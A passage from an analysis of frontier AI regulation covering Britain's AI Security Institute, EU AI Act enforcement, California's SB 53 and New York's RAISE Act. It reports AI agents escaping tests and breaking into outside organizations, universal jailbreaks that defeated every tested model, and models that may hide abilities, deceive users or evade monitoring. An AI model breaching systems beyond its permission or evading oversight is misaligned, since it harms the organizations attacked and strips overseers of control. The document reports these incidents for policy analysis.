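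But Britain has followed only part of this advice. It acquired expertise and left companies to decide what information it could access. Winter and Bullock's idea of capacity also includes legal authority. They want reporting requirements, powers to gather information, whistleblower protections, and both voluntary and mandatory government testing. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible.

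It is also unclear when a government should stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late. In November 2026 the institute told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter added that the institute remained "highly uncertain", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Legislation also takes years, so a government that waits for more certainty before starting on it may act too late.

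### Access that others can withdraw

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports this, citing Politico, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organizations, so the institute could not test a successor to the model behind its best-known finding.

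The institute lost only some of its access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On 12 October Narayan announced that talks with the developers and the US government had preserved the institute's access, and that it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, when asked how long this would last, he said a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

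A British law would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would help against a reluctant company, as in 2024. But if the US government forbade a company to share a model that British law required it to share, the company could obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain.

Even with full access, the institute can only report what it finds. According to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, no British regulator has the power to test an AI system before release or to block a dangerous one. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them.

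Voluntary testing can still do some good. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets around all of a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tried. The government says the institute works with developers to find and fix such weaknesses, but it is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to this work.

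### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In January 2025 the government said it would shortly consult on such a law and give the institute a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The Tony Blair Institute cites media reports that the bill would have made developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned the government's institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill by December 2025, and it has not introduced one since.

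The loss of the plan for an arm's-length body matters for the institute's integrity. The institute published its November letter because the Prime Minister asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Burnham wanted the public to hear that warning, but a prime minister might prefer to keep an embarrassing warning private. Parliament has also had trouble getting the institute's attention. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request.

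Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, with members from both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body that could impose sanctions. The proposed bill would cover the whole AI supply chain, set stricter duties for riskier systems, and ban some uses outright.

In November the Commons business committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill that focuses more on high-risk systems. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, with powers to demand independent verification of safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release and suspend a service. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and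 the regulator would enforce the resulting rules. Keeping the two bodies separate could protect the institute's cooperation with developers, who may be less open with testers who can punish them. But the regulator would need enough technical staff to understand the institute's findings.

Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, also introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralizing or evading human authorities. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considers the bill unlikely to progress far, since it lacks government support and bills from individual members rarely become law.

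The government has so far preferred to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as energy and health care. It rejected an amendment that would have created a "kill switch" for AI, arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop others from building or misusing them elsewhere. Narayan announced plans to strengthen the bill on 12 October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. A week later the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents, with more detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

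Commentators disagree about how far the new provisions go. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that they would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests and impose sanctions if an energy company or data center relied on their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, considers the AI clause too weak. He describes it as a power to gather information after an incident involving a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and notes that reporting near misses would be voluntary. Even on Smith's reading, the rules would cover a developer because an essential service depends on its model, regardless of how much compute went into training it, which makes the bill a poor substitute for the law Labour promised.

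Smith also warns that regulation could limit Britain's access to new models. She cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so such a law can't have caused the delays there.

On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". He asked developers to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they are still free to decline. The Commons business committee also wants an international agreement, but says pursuing one must not delay safeguards at home.

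## 2024–2026: The European Union's rules and the office that enforces them

The European Union passed its AI law before finding people to enforce it, whereas Britain hired testers and put off legislation. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcement.

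### Which models the rules cover

The Act places light duties on developers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* sets the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 operations, if the model can generate language. Every developer of a model above that threshold must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

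Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the examples. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure capabilities before training, so the Act presumes that a model meets this test if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and SB 53. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving computation to those stages.

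A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may submit arguments with the notification to rebut the presumption, by showing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, the full duties apply. The best candidate for a rebuttal is probably a model that used a lot of compute but performs well below the current frontier, since the legal test compares it with the most advanced models.

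The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. If at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use a model, the Commission presumes the model has a high impact on the European market. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

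The Commission's power to designate models partly addresses Newsom's complaint that a compute threshold misses dangerous small models. The Commission could designate a small general-purpose model with unusual hacking skills, but not a system that only searches for toxic molecules, because such a system is not a general-purpose model.

### What developers must do

The Act adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act states these duties in a few lines and does not specify how thorough the testing must be or how much risk is acceptable.

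The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its Safety and Security chapter takes a developer through roughly these steps:

1. Write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each. It also estimates when the company's models will reach the next level.
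2. Identify the risks. The developer must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others and write scenarios of how each could come about.
3. Test the model. Testers have to draw out its abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and allow for the possibility that it hides them. Independent outsiders must test it too, unless it is as safe as a model already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified.
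4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep it off the market.
5. Protect the model's weights against thieves, including the company's own staff.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, with the test results and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months.
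7. Report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The third step would rule out the hypothetical developer's trick of stopping every test after an hour, if someone at the AI Office reads the report closely enough to notice. But the office doesn't have to approve the report. A company can submit it and release the model the same day, so the rules are much less strict than the licensing some people proposed in 2023.

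### What signing the Code changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

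Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while Meta has to do so by other adequate means. Signing gives no legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for companies that follow formal European standards. But the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines also promise signatories more trust and tell other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Departing from the Code is not an offence in itself, whereas a large developer in California breaks the law if it departs from its own framework.

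The difference could matter for outside testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The Act's article on these models requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention external testers. The explicit requirement to use them is in the Code. Meta could therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough, and the Commission would have to decide whether to accept that.

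### The powers since August 2026

Christoph describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel has raised an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. At this stage the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can close the case by making them binding.

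The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million is the higher figure only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 percent is more than €9 billion, according to Christoph.

Detailed rules for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets officials demand access to a model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and its internal state while they interact with it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. Britain's institute, by contrast, can test only the version a company chooses to provide.

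The Commission can require a developer to turn off logging of what the Commission's evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see which tests they ran and prepare its next model for those tests.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they had a contract with the developer, or any other developer, in the previous twelve months. The developer can object to an expert it considers unqualified or insufficiently independent. This safeguard is sensible but may be hard to satisfy. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and developers are the obvious employers for those who are.

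Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then see the evidence, though only its outside lawyers and technical advisers can see some documents. A case could easily take longer than a model stays at the frontier. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it formally opens a case, if there is a risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding of a breach.

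### From questions to a possible formal case

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect them from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, mainly those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

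Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as legally binding, but according to Euractiv, a company that does not answer the first one risks a fine only after the Commission has sent a second. Even so, DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Virkkunen as confirming that all the companies had answered the safety questions.

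Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three other organizations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. Euronews reported that by mid-October the AI Office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily were insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, could not independently verify the report.

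On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Code's deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they are of little use if its monitoring misses one. The August question about monitoring may therefore matter more than the questions about individual incidents.

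The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone under these rules.

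This pace is not slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph recalls that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Whether the Act covers tests that go wrong

The Act's drafters left unclear whether its exemption for testing would block a case against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The incidents happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts them outside the AI Office's authority.

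The Commission could counter that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. KultureGeek points to this duty, and Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption should also offer less protection where the company was testing a model that customers could already use.

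If the companies' reading prevailed, the office could still act on a model after its release, but it would have little authority before then, when these agents attacked other organizations. The reference to development would then have little purpose, which is a reason to prefer the Commission's reading. A court may have to decide between the two.

The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The Commission itself decides on fines under the AI Act. This avoids the uneven enforcement of European privacy law, which depends on 27 national authorities. But the Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations with Washington, so it would find a tariff threat harder to ignore than a separate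 agency would.

### An office of 145 people

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to Soares, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, though it has no law to enforce.

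Critics think the office is much too small. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organization, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wrote in an article republished by the European Business Review that he wanted more than 200 people in two of the office's units.

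The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people, a large improvement but still well short of either target. The office has also taken on the supervision of AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

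Even with money for posts, the AI Office may not attract the right people. The Commission pays its staff according to fixed EU grades, so it can't raise an offer to compete with an AI company. Many of its contract staff can stay for only a limited number of years, and an engineer who has learned to evaluate frontier models at the AI Office would be valuable to the companies it supervises.

The Commission also relies on outside help. The EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos, supports the department that houses the AI Office. According to a European Commission information page, the office has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the tender is for evaluating AI agents. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at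 AI companies. The channel costs little and could bring in information that a company would not volunteer.

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, including Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 white paper, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the European Commission, they serve for two years at a time and most work at universities. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and the difficulty of monitoring new models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can request information and formally alert the office to a systemic risk. The regulation that established the panel, published on EUR-Lex, calls for public declarations of interest. The panel gives the Commission access to people it could not hire, but members with other jobs can't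 read every model report or spend weeks repeating a company's tests.

The seriousness of the shortage depends on what the office tries to do. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, and 38 safety specialists can probably question those companies competently. Checking the answers takes more people. Uuk describes an open letter in which several organizations, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Ansari likewise warns that a regulator relying on declared figures may not notice if a developer has left out a training run.

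### Whether the line catches too many models

The number of models above 10^25 operations adds to the problem. Many companies can afford a training run of that size, and the 165 models forecast for the end of 2028 would amount to more than four for each current member of the safety team. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Under the same forecast, the higher threshold would cover roughly half as many models.

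The Act lets the Commission change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but sets no schedule or formula for doing so. The Commission has also limited the work in practice. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had not sent the August safety requests to every developer, because officials had already been in close contact with some of them. A model above the threshold need not receive the same scrutiny as GPT-6 Astra.

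Raising the threshold would save companies more work than it would save the AI Office. Under the present threshold, the developer of a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations has to notify the Commission and, if it wants an exemption, prove that the model is harmless. With a higher threshold, the office would have to find the dangerous models in that range and justify designating each one. A small office would struggle to do that, particularly if developers no longer had to tell it about those models. If the duties are too heavy for companies behind the frontier, the Commission could keep the notification requirement at 10^25 and grant exemptions more readily.

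## 2025–2026: State laws turn from models to large developers

The European Union relies mainly on training compute to decide which developers need close supervision. California and New York also use a compute threshold, but most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York settled the final text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. By then compute had become a weaker guide to what a model can do, and some critics wanted lawmakers to regulate companies instead of models.

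### How compute became a weaker guide

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that many people had expected a massive model trained with much more compute than GPT-4. They got o1 instead, which was far better than other frontier models at math and programming.

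The smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models at programming and math. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put its size at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure could be wrong. By the formula 6 × N × D, a model of that size would have to be trained on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than ten times the 15.6 trillion in the earlier example, so SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

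Reasoning models also do better with more computation per question. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^13 operations to write a 100-token answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 2 × 10^15, a hundred times as much. The extra reasoning may let it solve a problem it otherwise would not, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

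Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains abilities that took far more compute to create than its own training used. Even among OpenAI's flagship models, more training compute no longer reliably meant a better model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, though OpenAI has not published either figure.

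Deciding what to count also became harder. The later stages of training, once about 1 percent of the total computation, had grown to 10 to 20 percent by mid-2025, according to industry observers whom Ball and Ramakrishnan cite. A model whose initial run uses 9 × 10^25 operations stays below the 10^26 threshold if later training makes up 1 percent of the total, but reaches about 1.1 × 10^26 if it makes up 20 percent.

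Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions a legislature would have to answer. Should a developer count the compute it used to generate synthetic training data? If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the lost work count twice? If a model keeps learning after its release, does all later use count as training? If two states answered differently, the same model might fall under the law in only one of them.

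These problems mostly allow capable models to stay below the threshold, while falling costs bring more models above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed today's thresholds anyway, but by then so will many models far from the frontier.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore favor entity-based regulation, with a company's research spending as one possible test of whether the rules cover it. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

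Ball and Ramakrishnan first consider whether another feature of models could replace compute as the basis for coverage. Lawmakers could regulate any model with a dangerous ability, but researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Such a rule would also discourage developers from looking for dangers, because finding one would subject them to the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI law should mainly help the public and the government learn what the risks are, so its coverage shouldn't depend on knowing them already.

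Some risks also have little to do with any single model. A company might fail to guard an algorithmic secret that would let a foreign government build powerful models. It might hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two may be unsafe together, and a rule that applies to models one at a time could fail to address this risk.

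Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules don't solve the problem either. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users will rarely be able to detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives. Lawmakers would also have to foresee the important uses of a general-purpose technology. To show how burdensome such rules can be, Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems involved in important decisions about consumers. It defined such decisions so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

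Companies change more slowly than models. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate a widely used model and the developer has to keep monitoring it.

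Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A legislator without technical training can understand that threshold, and it exempts small companies. The duties could range from disclosure to constant inspections like those at nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these, though they consider some meaningful transparency requirement justified.

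A company-wide rule also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. Under an entity-based law, a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or using. It would also report before any decision likely to substantially increase its models' abilities or risks.

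A company might respond by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labor and bankruptcy law. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier. This is convincing for companies under common control, but less so for a loose partnership in which one company supplies the chips and another trains the model.

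Cheap dangerous models are a harder problem. If a small company, or a criminal with a downloaded model, can one day do what only a frontier model can do now, a law for big spenders won't cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still create new risks that need special attention, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They claim only that entity-based rules should be one part of a wider policy, and their reply supports that claim.

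A third difficulty is that some laboratories spend billions before they sell anything. A test based on revenue, like the one California chose, would not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test is based on spending, so it would apply from the first year of heavy investment.

### What the California Report advised

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice on regulating AI. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had prominently opposed the bill, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The group published its conclusions in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) and took no position on any particular bill.

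Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing one. A threshold could measure the compute used to develop a model or the model's effect on society, for example by counting its users. The best threshold may differ for policies on disclosure, outside assessment and reports of harm. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to change a threshold's number or replace its measure as the technology developed.

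This is more cautious than Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which would make a company's characteristics the main test. But both are compatible with a law that uses compute to identify frontier models and company size to decide which companies have heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought pairing a model-based test with duties for the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step.

SB 53 followed the advice on updating. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature has to pass another law to change a number in the definitions.

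### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes it as adopting key elements of the California Report. The law combines a compute threshold with the revenue test for large developers (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The compute count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which answers one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions, but the law doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs.

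Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not count losses in share value as property damage.

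A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic and what safeguards it then applies. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, but it could weaken its own rules without anyone's approval.

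SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a new model, listing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also state how much outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 doesn't require them to give officials an unredacted framework.

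The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This matters in a system based on disclosure because the state can punish a company for misdescribing its precautions even if no accident has happened, though someone still has to discover that the statement is false.

Employees are one possible source of that information. Frontier developers may not retaliate against a worker who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as long as the worker has reasonable cause to believe it. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as salespeople, have to rely on California's general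 whistleblower law.

A large developer must also set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give each person who files one a monthly update on what it has done in response. If a worker sues and shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. If the worker wins, the court can order the company to pay their legal fees. These rules give the state a source of information inside the company without requiring the state to hire more engineers, but they depend on a worker being willing to risk their career.

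SB 53 requires developers to send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office must review the reports, but the law doesn't give it power to demand further information. From 2027, the office will publish anonymous, aggregated information about the reports every year. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

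### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The shared thresholds avoid much of the confusion that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared would arise if states counted compute differently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports identical, though New York adds that a company must describe its practices "in detail".

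New York gives developers less time than California does to report a critical safety incident. They have 72 hours from deciding that one has happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. Large developers need the office's agreement to change the schedule for their quarterly summaries of internal risks. In California, a developer only has to choose a reasonable schedule and inform the state.

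A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's main owners and the people the office can contact, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Unlike the licenses that some researchers proposed in 2023, the statement doesn't require the state to find the model safe. The fees add to the state's capacity by covering the office's expenses, but the office still has to find and hire people who understand the reports.

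The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers. The office can separately fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits included in earlier drafts, though Illinois lawmakers took up the idea of audits. California therefore gives more protection to employees who volunteer information, but New York will have an office better equipped to question developers.

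### Four invented developers

The table applies the two state laws and Ball and Ramakrishnan's test to four imaginary companies. "Spending" means yearly spending on AI research and development.

| Developer | Training compute | Spending | Revenue | SB 53 and RAISE Act | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $40 billion | All duties | Covered |
| Research lab | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | $20 million | A few duties, no fines for breaking them | Covered |
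| Open-weight developer | 4 × 10^25 | $400 million | $600 million | No duties | Not covered |
| Modifier | 10^24 added to another company's model | $10 million | $50 million | Probably no duties | Not covered |

All these rules target companies like the giant. A $1 million fine would be 0.0025 percent of its revenue, so bad publicity or a court order would probably worry it more.

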